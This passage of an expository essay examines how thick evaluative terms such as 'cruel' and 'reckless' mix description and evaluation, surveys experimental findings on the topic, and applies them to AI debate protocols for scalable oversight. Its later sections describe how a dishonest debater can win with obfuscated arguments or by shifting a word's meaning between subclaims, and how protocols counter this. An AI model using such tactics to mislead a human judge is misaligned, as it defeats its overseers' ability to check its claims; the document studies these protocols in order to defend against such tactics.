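A defender of the semantic view can reply that the carnival enthusiast is not using *lewd* literally, or that the sentences are odder than they first seem. Eklund has explored a more radical reply, that the meaning of *chaste* is inconsistent. On this account, the word entails that restraint is good but also applies to people whose restraint does not make them good, and competent speakers can reject the entailment.

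The linguistic evidence depends largely on whose judgments one trusts. Pascale Willemsen, writing in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, observes that the "linguistic data" in this debate were philosophers' own intuitions about what most people would find odd. Philosophers who have defended a theory for years may judge the sentences differently from other people.

### Presupposition or background

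Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic treat the evaluation as a presupposition. On their account, someone who says "Sarah is generous" asserts roughly that Sarah is willing to give to others without expecting anything back, and takes for granted that such willingness is good in some way.

Felka and Franzén object that a speaker can usually put a presupposition into an "if" clause. "If there is a president, the president is a Democrat" makes sense, but "If open sexual display is bad, then Mick is lewd" does not. Cepollaro and Stojanovic reply that the gender information in *she* is also hard to put into an "if" clause, though Felka and Franzén dispute their example. Another difference is that a false presupposition often leaves nothing to assess as true or false. Since France has no king, it is hard to say whether "the king of France is bald" is true. But people who see nothing bad in sexual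 display can still say whether Mick is lewd.

Explaining the evaluation in thick terms as conventional implicature has the opposite problem. Replacing *but* with *and* removes the contrast from "tall but agile", whereas nobody has a neutral replacement for *rude* or *heroic*.

Felka and Franzén also propose a new test, based on the linguist Oswald Ducrot's work on French. We can say "I find the Norwegian teacher nice" but not "I find the nice teacher Norwegian". Both sentences convey that the teacher is nice, but only the first makes this the main point. "I find" seems to need an evaluation as the main point of what follows. Since "I find him generous" and "I find it courageous" are fine, Felka and Franzén conclude that the evaluation in these words is not just a presupposition or a conventional implicature. "I find Klaus a kraut" sounds wrong, which again suggests that slurs work differently.

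"I find" seems to require more than a vague word, even though some people accept "I find him tall". "I find him taller than his brother" is bad, while "I find meat-eating crueler than child abuse" is grammatically fine, however implausible. This supports Felka and Franzén, though they leave open whether a purely pragmatic view could still be right.

Pekka Väyrynen defended such a view in 2013. He thinks the evaluation is an implication that normally stays in the background. When someone calls a show lewd, her main point is that the show belongs to a certain category. Listeners also take her to disapprove, because everyone knows that most people who call a show lewd disapprove of it. The evaluation becomes the topic only when somebody challenges it, and a speaker can then set it aside. The implication is not an ordinary conversational implicature, since "it's lewd, but I don't mean it's bad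 in any way" still sounds odd.

This explains both projection and the carnival example with one mechanism. But Väyrynen's view would face a problem if *good* and *wrong* behaved the same way. A person who rejects morality altogether might avoid the question "Was it wrong?" just as others avoid "Is she chaste?", yet few philosophers would conclude that *wrong* has no evaluative meaning.

### What a neutral "reckless" would amount to

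If the semantic view is right, a debater who offers to use *reckless* neutrally is introducing a new word, like one of Millgram's starred terms. Proving that the council was "reckless" in the new sense would not prove the original charge.

If Cepollaro and Stojanovic are right, she asserts a description but presupposes that whatever fits it is bad. Listeners usually accept a presupposition unless someone objects, so the judge might come to condemn the council without hearing any argument for doing so. Her opponent could prevent this by asking her to defend "exposing people to risk in this way is bad" as a separate subclaim.

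Väyrynen's view is the most favourable to her, because it lets her use *reckless* to classify the decision if she makes clear that she is not condemning anyone. The judge might still hear condemnation, but out of habit rather than because of what the word means.

Even then, the classification might not be purely factual. These arguments concern only what Elstein and Hurka call the global evaluation, such as the judgment that reckless acts are bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can take the global evaluation out of a word's meaning but leave an embedded evaluation in. A debater could therefore set aside whether recklessness is bad and still have to show that the benefits of reopening the playground were *too small to justify* the risk.

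### Asking ordinary speakers

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, ran the first experiment on how ordinary speakers respond when someone cancels the evaluation in a thick term. They recruited 868 native English speakers online and trained them in what counts as a contradiction. The 779 who passed the training read sentences such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." They rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

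Some groups judged six positive words, including *honest*, *courageous* and *friendly*, and others judged six negative ones, including *cruel*, *rude* and *selfish*. Other groups judged sentences that cancelled either an ordinary conversational implicature or part of a word's accepted meaning. If the evaluation were only a conversational implicature, people should have found it as easy to cancel as the suggestion that someone who ate "some of the cookies" did not eat them all.

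| What the speaker cancels | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the particular conversation | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that usually comes with a word, such as *some* | 3.04 |
| Praise of someone's behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise of someone's character | 6.22 |
| Condemnation of someone's character | 7.21 |
| Condemnation of someone's behaviour | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's meaning, such as that a couch is furniture | 7.33 |

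Participants found it much harder to cancel the evaluation than a conversational implicature. The condemnation in negative words was about as hard to cancel as part of a word's meaning, but the praise in positive words was easier to cancel. Willemsen and Reuter concluded that the results favour the semantic view, although the evaluation in thick terms was slightly easier to cancel overall than that view predicts.

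The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this conclusion. The results are evidence against treating the evaluation as an ordinary conversational implicature, but Väyrynen also predicts that flat denials will sound bad. To test his view, researchers would have to ask people about indirect sentences like "Whether or not it's a good thing, Isolde is chaste". Willemsen and Reuter accept part of this, saying their results do not rule out presupposition or conventional implicature.

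Their choice of words also limits the experiment. They excluded words connected with religion and sexual morality to avoid evaluations that many people reject. This was sensible, but it ruled out *chaste* and *lewd*, the words philosophers use most often to argue against the semantic view. The experiment also did not test *reckless*.

The ratings probably measure more than meaning. When participants judged behaviour, *cruel* scored 8.05 and *honest* 5.12. A sentence using the word *lake*, chosen as a clear case of cancelling a word's meaning, scored 6.10, well below *cruel*. But it is implausible that *cruel* is more closely tied to being bad than *lake* is to its definition.

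### Why praise seems easier to take back

Willemsen and Reuter call the gap between positive and negative words a polarity effect, and no theory of thick terms had predicted it. One explanation is that people can easily imagine someone being too honest or honest for the wrong reasons, but find it hard to imagine someone being cruel in a good way. Participants took slightly longer over the positive words, as they might if they were thinking of exceptions. But the effect appeared for both single acts and character, and this explanation works less well for character, since honesty is usually a good trait even if it sometimes leads to a bad act.

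In *The polarity effect of evaluative language*, Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) found that the effect persisted when they changed the form of the sentence and that it also occurred with thin terms such as *good* and *bad*. This makes it risky to treat a low rating as evidence that an evaluation lies outside a word's meaning. *Good* seems to have no meaning beyond praise, so if people find that praise easier to take back than the condemnation in *bad*, the reason is presumably not that the praise lies outside the word's meaning.

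Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, tested something closer to the debater's offer. Each of 700 English speakers read a sentence in which a speaker used a word, denied saying anything positive or negative, and added "I mean this in a fully neutral way." For negative thick terms, the average rating was clearly on the "contradiction" side of the scale. For positive ones, it was 4.90, very close to the midpoint of 5, but people disagreed sharply. Few chose a number near the middle, and the most common answers were 1 and 9.

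Willemsen and colleagues explain this by what people expect of one another. A shop assistant who gives the right change is honest, but she has only done what everyone expects and hardly deserves praise. People can therefore call her honest without meaning to praise her. Cruelty and rudeness fall below what people expect, so people can't call someone cruel in a similarly neutral way. In a second experiment, with 340 participants, negative behaviour departed further from expectations than positive behaviour did. In a third, people took a positive word to convey little or no praise when the person it described had only met expectations.

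If this is right, a debater will have trouble persuading ordinary judges that she means *reckless* neutrally, because it is a negative word. The person defending the council may find it easier to call the decision *bold* without seeming to praise it. So a judge should not assume that the two sides are equally neutral just because both have promised to be.

More recent evidence casts doubt on the polarity effect itself. *Thickness is more than affective valence* (2026) compared thick terms in English, Dutch and Italian with other descriptive words that feel equally pleasant or unpleasant. *Sunny*, for example, may feel as pleasant as *smart* without evaluating anybody. The study used the cancelling test, a task in which people fill in a missing word, and records of which words people associate with one another. Thick terms behaved differently from the other words, even when the two sets felt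 almost equally pleasant or unpleasant. But the study found no reliable difference between positive and negative thick terms, or between moral thick terms and words such as *smart* and *tasty*.

*An experimental and computational study of thick terms* (2022) gave automatic positive and negative associations a key role in explaining how these words combine evaluation and description. The 2026 finding about feeling suggests that such associations are not enough to explain this. The 2026 results also conflict with the earlier English studies on polarity, and it is not yet clear whether the difference comes from the languages, the words or the methods.

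None of these studies could show whether anything is really good or bad. Surveys might establish that *witch* means someone with magical powers, but not whether witches exist. Similarly, even if every English speaker used *cruel* to mean something bad, philosophers could still disagree about whether badness is a property that acts have.

### Moral judgment and "intentionally", "know" and "cause"

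Willemsen and Reuter suggest another explanation for the polarity effect. A misunderstood insult can damage someone's reputation, so people may be reluctant to let a speaker take back a negative word. They may call her inconsistent when they really disapprove of what she said. To make this plausible, Willemsen and Reuter cite evidence that moral judgments affect how people use words that do not seem moral. This evidence also bears on which subclaims a debate can treat as factual.

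The best-known example is an experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who learns that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who heard this story, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story, except that the programme *helped* the environment. Only 23 percent of them said he helped it intentionally, although he cared just as little about it.

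In 2018 a large replication project called Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment with thousands of people in many countries and again found a large difference. James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter had reported a similar pattern for *know* in 2010. People were more willing to say that the chairman knew his programme would harm the environment than that he knew it would help the environment, even though he had the same evidence in both stories.

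People's use of *cause* also varies with their moral judgments. In a 2008 study by Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a university department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but tells professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take one pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did.

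The psychologist Mark Alicke had found something similar in 1992, using a story about a driver who speeds home and has an accident. People were more likely to name the driver as the main cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than to hide an anniversary present for them. Alicke treated this as a bias, in which people exaggerate the driver's role in the accident because they want to blame him. The example supports this explanation well, since it is hard to see how the driver's reason for speeding could affect what caused the crash.

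Other explanations do not imply that people are making a mistake. Knobe came to think that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe suggested that people pick out a cause by imagining what should have happened instead, which would explain why they focus on the professor who broke the rule. Justin Sytsma and his colleagues have argued that the everyday word *caused* is close in meaning to *was responsible for*, which would make it partly evaluative.

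The chairman experiment also has a pragmatic explanation, which Fred Adams and Annie Steadman gave in 2004. "He didn't do it intentionally" is a common excuse, so participants may have avoided saying it because it would suggest that the chairman was not to blame, rather than because they thought he meant to harm the environment. They would then be using *intentionally* to convey blame, much as Väyrynen thinks people use *lewd* to convey disapproval.

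Even the names of occupations can be used to evaluate. A debater might say that the consultant who warned the council is not a *true* scientist because she does not care about finding the truth, even if she has a doctorate, a laboratory and many publications. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) credit Prasada, Newman and Knobe with the original account of these "dual-character" concepts, and describe a continuing debate about how their descriptive and normative sides fit together. A judge can avoid the ambiguity by asking about the consultant's qualifications or her methods.

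### "The council knowingly caused the harm"

Suppose some children fall ill after the playground reopens, and a debater offers "the council knowingly caused the harm" as a factual leaf. The experiments suggest that the judge's answer may depend partly on whether she already thinks the council behaved badly. If Alicke is right, the leaf is factual, but judges will tend to get it wrong in a predictable direction. If Sytsma is right, judges may be using *caused* correctly, but the leaf is not purely factual. In both cases, a debater could benefit from describing the councillors as callous before asking the judge what they caused.

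Taking the majority view of several judges would not necessarily help. It can cancel out errors that judges make in different directions, but a bias that most people share would still affect the majority view.

It would be better to replace the leaf with narrower ones that leave less room for moral judgment. For example, "they knew" could become "the councillors had read the consultant's letter before they voted", and "the council caused the harm" could become "the children would have had less lead in their blood if the playground had stayed closed". Nobody has shown that such wording removes the influence of moral judgment altogether.

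These leaves are easier to check, but together they establish less than the original. The children would also have had less lead in their blood if their parents had kept them at home, or if whoever contaminated the soil had disposed of the lead safely. To single out the council as the cause, the debaters may have to argue about what each of these people should have done.

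## What debate protocols require of a decomposition

Narrow leaves such as "the councillors had read the consultant's letter" help a judge only if some rule turns her verdicts on them into a verdict on the original charge. Theorists of debate have worked out the conditions this rule must meet for an honest debater to win. Their results apply to any claim that a debater can break up in the right way, including claims about whether a prison is cruel.

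### Human judgment as an oracle

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step. An algorithm can query it but has no access to its inner workings. Li and colleagues treat human judgment as an oracle O, which takes a question u and returns O(u), 1 for yes or 0 for no.

A claim x has a correct answer L(x), which is also 1 or 0. Alice breaks x into q subclaims, y1 to yq, and proposes an answer to each, z1 to zq. The aggregation rule is an algorithm M that takes the claim, the subclaims and her answers, and returns an answer for x. It has to meet one condition:

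> If zi = L(yi) for every subclaim, then M(x, y, z) = L(x).

In other words, correct answers to the subclaims must produce the correct answer to the claim above them.

M may also reject a decomposition, in which case the debater who proposed it loses at once. M therefore doesn't have to handle every valid argument for x. But all parties must agree on M at the start, and people must be able to see that it gives the right result for the decompositions it accepts.

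Alice can divide each subclaim again, producing a tree. With ten subclaims per claim and four levels, the tree has 10,000 leaves. The correct answer to a leaf is defined as whatever the judge, acting as the oracle, answers when asked a single question. The theorems therefore concern whether a few short debates, each asking her one question, can reach the verdict that would follow from her answers to all 10,000 leaves, and they do not prove that any of those answers is right.

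### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so a debater could always find the false subclaim in an opponent's bad argument. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing which subclaim is false.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this problem arising at OpenAI in late 2019, in staged debates between people about physics puzzles. In one debate, Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not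 find the mistake.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example. Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of her subclaims is false. But finding a factor would take far more computing power than either has. If Bob, her opponent, has to identify a false subclaim, Alice will probably win.

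### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, presented a protocol that lets Bob win without finding the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only assigns probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether x is true, and Bob says how probable it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks x into subclaims.
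3. Bob assigns a probability to each possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The aggregation rule works out what these probabilities imply about x. If this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses them.
5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim in place of x.
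6. In the last round the judge answers the question, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer.

The stakes rise from round to round, so Bob cannot profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges. Bob can reply that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range is equally likely to be the one. His reply implies that the number is not prime, even though he gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability of 99 percent. Whichever range she picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

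A dishonest Bob can also use this trick against an honest argument. If a true claim depends on all 100 of Alice's subclaims, he can say that one of them must be false and still be only slightly wrong about each. An honest Alice can therefore count on winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error on each subclaim is at most ε, the chance of a wrong verdict on the claim is at most ρ times ε. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and helped correct it.

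Alice will usually lose with an unstable argument, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, because the protocol will not reward a false claim, though it may fail to reward a true one. Whether that is the safer mistake depends on the claim. If Alice cannot establish that an AI system is safe, this may only delay its release, but if she cannot establish that a prison is cruel, the prisoners remain in those conditions.

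In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into subclaims. The protocol prevents such arguments from winning, but people may still have no stable argument for many claims they care about.

### Checking one subclaim at random

The protocol from Li and colleagues handles the same class of problems more simply. Alice loses at once if the aggregation rule does not turn her answers to the subclaims into her answer to the main claim, or if Bob calculates that her argument's sensitivity to errors is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random to contest.

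In their example of the statistical assumption and the majority vote, suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption is unjustified, no more than half of the papers do, so she has lied about at least one sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, the probability that she lied about it is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, which is 1/4. A few repetitions will almost certainly expose her.

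Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption. A single lie would change the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to rule one out. Under the protocol, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

Bob only has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to choose the right probabilities, and he never needs to know which subclaim is false. This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

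### How to calculate sensitivity

Bob calculates a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims such that reversing all of Alice's answers to them reverses the verdict on the main claim. Bob gives every subclaim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible.

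Bob picks each subclaim with probability in proportion to the same weights. If Alice's main claim is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would reverse the verdict. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the probability that he is still on a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d.

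Suppose the main claim is a conjunction, true only if all q subclaims are true, and Alice says they all are. Reversing any one answer reverses the verdict, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity is therefore q. Over d levels, Bob needs roughly q^d debates, which is also the number of leaves, so he saves no work compared with checking every branch.

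Other rules require only some of the subclaims. Suppose a claim is true if at least t out of n features are present, and Alice says that k of them are, where k is at least t. To reverse the verdict, someone has to show that k − t + 1 of the features she listed are missing, which leaves only t − 1. Any set of that many is a sensitive block, so Bob can give each of her k features a weight of 1/(k − t + 1). He cannot do better by making the weights unequal, because some block would then fall below 1. The sensitivity is

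> k / (k − t + 1).

With 99 papers and a majority of 50, this is 50 if Alice claims 50 papers and 66/17 (just under 4) if she claims 66.

The formula works the same way for a thick term. Suppose a panel lists twelve features of harsh prisons, such as long solitary confinement, deliberate humiliation and refusal of medical care, and agrees to call a prison cruel if it has at least seven. Alice says a certain prison has ten. If the prison is not cruel by this rule, it has at most six, so at least four of her ten answers are false. Bob finds a false one with a probability of at least 4/10, and the sensitivity is 10/4, or 2.5.

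The table shows how many debates Bob needs for a 95 percent chance of exposing a false claim, if the tree has three levels with the same sensitivity at each.

| Features the rule requires | Features Alice claims | Sensitivity | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 12 | 12 | about 5,200 |
| 7 of 12 | 7 | 7 | about 1,000 |
| 7 of 12 | 10 | 2.5 | 46 |
| 7 of 12 | 12 | 2 | 23 |

Sensitivity also depends on which side Alice takes. If the rule requires all twelve features and she says that the prison is *not* cruel because it provides medical care, Bob only has to check the medical care, and the sensitivity is 1. Denying a long conjunction therefore takes much less checking than affirming it.

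A conjunction takes a lot of work to check only when it is long. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of *courageous* has only a few conditions, all of which must hold. With three conditions, the sensitivity would be 3, and a judge could answer all three questions.

No other protocol could do much better on the long ones. Li and colleagues prove that if the sensitivity is at least ρ at every level, any method that uses human judgment only by asking questions needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. The proof assumes that every leaf contains a different question.

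### A rule that everyone accepts beforehand

The panel's rule keeps sensitivity low, but it sometimes gives the wrong answer. A prison that tortures its inmates is cruel even if it has only two of the twelve features. The panel could change the rule to "at least seven features, or torture", but someone may then describe a prison that meets neither condition and is still cruel. If *cruel* is shapeless, no purely factual list of conditions will be complete.

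Two prisons cannot differ in cruelty without differing in some factual way, so a list of every possible prison, described in factual terms and paired with the right verdict, would meet the formal condition on M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that philosophers on both sides of that dispute refuse to count such a list as a moral principle, because it would be enormous, full of irrelevant detail and unable to explain anything. It would also fail as an aggregation rule, because nobody could write it down or check it.

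Richard Holton has defended a less extreme view, on which every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, people might find a good rule for each prison after studying it but be unable to write one rule in advance for all prisons.

The debaters could avoid part of this problem by using M's ability to refuse a decomposition. They could agree on a rule that covers only obvious cases, such as prisons that torture people, and have M refuse everything else. This would help with the obvious cases, but the cases people want to debate are unlikely to be obvious.

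### Features that count in different directions

The panel's rule also assumes that each feature always counts towards cruelty. Jonathan Dancy rejects this kind of assumption and defends *holism* about reasons, the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. For example, a remark's humor may be a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to make it at a funeral. Dancy calls the opposing view *atomism* and attributes it to Hare and W. D. Ross.

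Holism matters to debate because the judge decides each leaf separately. She may easily decide that a remark was funny, but if she doesn't know where someone made it, she cannot tell whether the humour made it more or less tactful. The debaters could ask her that instead, but she would then need the context they left out when they broke up the claim. Barnes and colleagues expect any successful form of debate to face a similar problem, because a small piece of an argument is often ambiguous without the rest. Their own rules let the judge read the earlier rounds for context, though this takes her longer.

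The debaters could also put the context into the aggregation rule. Under such a rule, humour could make a remark more tactful except at funerals, and the location could be a separate subclaim. Holism by itself excludes only rules that give every feature a fixed weight, so it allows a rule that specifies when a feature counts and in which direction.

But exceptions increase sensitivity. Suppose that under the rule, a kind remark is tactful unless one of twenty exceptions applies, and Alice says that the remark was kind and that no exception applies. If she is wrong about any one exception, the verdict changes. Each exception is therefore a sensitive block by itself, so the sensitivity is at least 20. If Kirchin is right that there is no limit to the facts that could reverse such a verdict, trying to list them all would make the rule more sensitive with each addition.

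This is a serious problem only when Bob does not know which exception applies. If he knows that the remark was made at a funeral, he can say so. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues used, debaters choose which objections to raise, so they can skip exceptions that both sides think irrelevant. The facts behind an accusation of tactlessness are usually easy for both debaters to find, but a flaw in a long research project may not be.

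### One definition throughout the tree

A dishonest debater can also exploit a word that changes its meaning from one subclaim to another. Suppose a prison's guards carry out strip searches only to look for knives. Alice argues that the searches are degrading, that degrading treatment is cruel, and that the searches are therefore cruel. If *degrading* means "embarrassing", the first subclaim is true but the second is false. If it means "intended to humiliate", the second may be true but the first is false. Whichever subclaim Bob challenges, Alice can choose the meaning that makes it true.

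In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to prove to show that a system trained by debate is safe. They point out that, in debate generally, judges who see only the leaves may accept each one without noticing that a term has changed its meaning between them. Checking more leaves would not help, because even a judge who answered every leaf in the tree would then reach the wrong conclusion.

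Ordinary words cause the same difficulty in physics. Barnes and colleagues used a puzzle in which an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but the water spills over only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increases. The honest debater found it hard to explain this to a judge in a few words.

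Barnes and colleagues propose *cross-examination* as a remedy. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the point when it wrote the ambiguous words. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit whichever part of the argument is now under attack.

They illustrate this with the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. The dishonest debater can reach five by claiming that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Both subclaims are true if "between" includes 5, but the debater has then counted 5 twice. When asked what "between" means, the copy has to say whether it includes 5. If it does, the honest debater can show that the ranges overlap. If it doesn't, the only prime in the second range is 7, so the second subclaim is false. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show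 the judge the contradiction.

In the prison debate, Bob could ask a copy of Alice whether a search that embarrassed prisoners, but was meant only to find weapons, would be degrading. If it says yes, he challenges the subclaim that degrading treatment is cruel. If it says no, he challenges the subclaim that the searches are degrading. Alice only has to apply "degrading" consistently, not define it in factual terms.

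In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, Barnes and colleagues worry that a debater might avoid giving any answer specific enough to contradict. They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, which could make training unstable. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, and Buhl and colleagues list combining the two as an open problem.

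Thick terms add a difficulty because even an honest debater may not have a complete definition of them. If Elstein and Hurka are right, the meaning of many thick terms leaves some cases open. Honest copies of Alice might then disagree about an unusual search. Bob could present this disagreement as a contradiction unless the rules allow a copy to say that a case is unclear.

### Leaves that contain evaluations

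Both sets of theorems require only that a leaf be a question the oracle answers in one step. The question doesn't have to be factual, so "Was this search degrading?" qualifies as well as "Did the guards search forty prisoners in June?"

Shapelessness therefore threatens a decomposition into purely empirical subclaims, but not one whose final subclaims can be evaluative. The debaters could still agree that a prison is cruel if it causes serious suffering without a good enough reason, and ask the judge whether the suffering was serious and whether the reason was good enough. The facts would help her answer, but she could still use her own judgment.

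This proposal needs principles that connect one evaluation with another, such as "if an action is just then it is morally permissible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, distinguishes such principles from those that start from purely non-moral facts. Philosophers who doubt that ethics has principles disagree about the ones that connect evaluations. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling accept that the justice of an action is always a reason in its favour. Dancy rejects even principles like this one. If he is right, no general rule could connect *serious suffering* and *no good enough reason* with *cruel*, and the judge might have to treat the question of whether the prison was cruel as a single leaf.

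Dancy would not regard this as a disaster. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, he thinks people can mostly be relied on to do what is right in the circumstances without principles. But in a debate with a single leaf, the judge would have to consider everything relevant about the prison at once, and people use debate because some questions are too large for that.

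Evaluative leaves also make the protocol depend more on the assumption that the oracle is right. Buhl and colleagues treat good human input as a separate requirement and expect it to be one of the hardest to meet, even though their proposal excludes value judgments. They worry about systematic mistakes and suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Low sensitivity protects a verdict against a few isolated mistakes, but not against one mistake that affects many leaves. For example, a judge who thinks that prisoners deserve whatever happens to them may wrongly answer no to all ten of Alice's features.

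The model also assumes that each question has one answer. Two judges who disagree about whether an embarrassing search is degrading are in effect different oracles, and the winner of a debate may depend on which of them decides it. Buhl and colleagues allow for an average or a sample of several judges, which would make the answers more stable. Alice would then do best by predicting the group's answer, and her win would show that the group would call the prison cruel, though the group could be wrong.

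## A debate about recklessness taken apart step by step

The playground debate is small enough to break down fully into its leaves. The town and its numbers are invented for illustration, but the legal definitions and the US limits on lead in soil are real.

Alice argues that the council was reckless, and Bob denies it. They agree on these facts:

- Soil samples from the playground contained an average of 480 parts per million (ppm) of lead.
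- About 120 children would visit three times a week over the summer, and 40 of them are under six.
- If the playground reopened at once, each of these 40 would have a 4 percent chance of ending the summer with more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood because of the soil.
- Covering the bare soil with clean wood chips would have cut that chance to 1 percent. It would have cost $20,000 and delayed the reopening by two weeks.
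- The consultant explained all this in a letter, and five of the seven councillors voted to reopen at once without the wood chips.

These numbers are roughly in line with US practice. In October 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency set a screening level of 200 ppm for lead in residential soil at contaminated sites, and a "removal management level" of 600 ppm, which helps officials decide where to remove lead. It also adopted 5 micrograms per decilitre as its target for lead in children's blood. The agency did not write these levels for playgrounds, but 480 ppm falls between the two soil levels, so it is neither trivial nor extreme.

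### A legal definition of "reckless"

To divide her claim, Alice can use the definition of recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the accused knew about.

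This gives Alice four subclaims: the councillors consciously disregarded a risk, the risk was substantial, it was unjustifiable, and disregarding it was a gross deviation from proper conduct. The aggregation rule requires all four to be true. With so few subclaims, the argument is not very sensitive to errors, and a judge could easily decide each one.

The Code's definition is for criminal trials, and people often use "reckless" more loosely. If the councillors had never opened the letter, they would at most have been *negligent* under the Code, which uses that word for people who should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Alice and Bob need to agree on the Code's definition before they start, or Bob could win on a technicality that most of the town would reject.

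### Conscious disregard

Alice divides this element into two leaves for each of the five councillors: that the councillor read the letter before the vote, and that the councillor believed there was a real chance of harm. Email records and the minutes of the meeting can settle the first. The second is harder to settle because one councillor had told a friend that consultants always exaggerate.

Simons (2003) points out in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* that the Code is unclear about people who see some risk but think it is tiny. In a New York case, a man who believed he could stop people's heartbeats fatally stabbed someone in the chest, expecting to do no harm. The state's highest court ruled that the jury should have been allowed to consider negligent homicide as well as reckless manslaughter. But a Texas court upheld a conviction for reckless manslaughter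 after a contest to see whether one person could open a knife before the other drew a loaded gun. The court seems to have thought it irrelevant whether the defendant considered the risk minimal.

The debaters therefore have to decide how large a risk the councillors must have believed they were taking to count as reckless. Whether each councillor believed the risk was that large is then a question of fact, even if it is difficult to prove.

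*Disregard* is ambiguous too. If it means going ahead despite a risk, the vote settles the matter. If it means giving the risk less weight than it deserved, the judge has to evaluate how much weight it deserved. Alice should choose the first meaning, since that question comes up again under *unjustifiable*.

According to Simons, the Code's official commentary is fairly clear that a reckless person must know the risk is substantial but need not know it is unjustifiable. So a councillor who sincerely thought the risk was worth taking could still be reckless.

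### A substantial risk

The size of the risk depends on how the debaters describe it. Each young child has a 4 percent chance of ending the summer above the blood lead target. If the children's chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 will do so is

> 1 − 0.96^40 ≈ 0.80,

or about 80 percent. Simons considers a reading of the Code on which *substantial* sets a fixed threshold, such as 5 percent. On that reading, the risk to any particular child is not substantial, but the risk that some child will be affected is.

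In a criminal trial, the definition of the offence would specify which risk matters. Alice and Bob have no such definition, so they have to agree on a description of the risk. Otherwise Bob will correctly cite 4 percent and Alice will correctly cite 80 percent.

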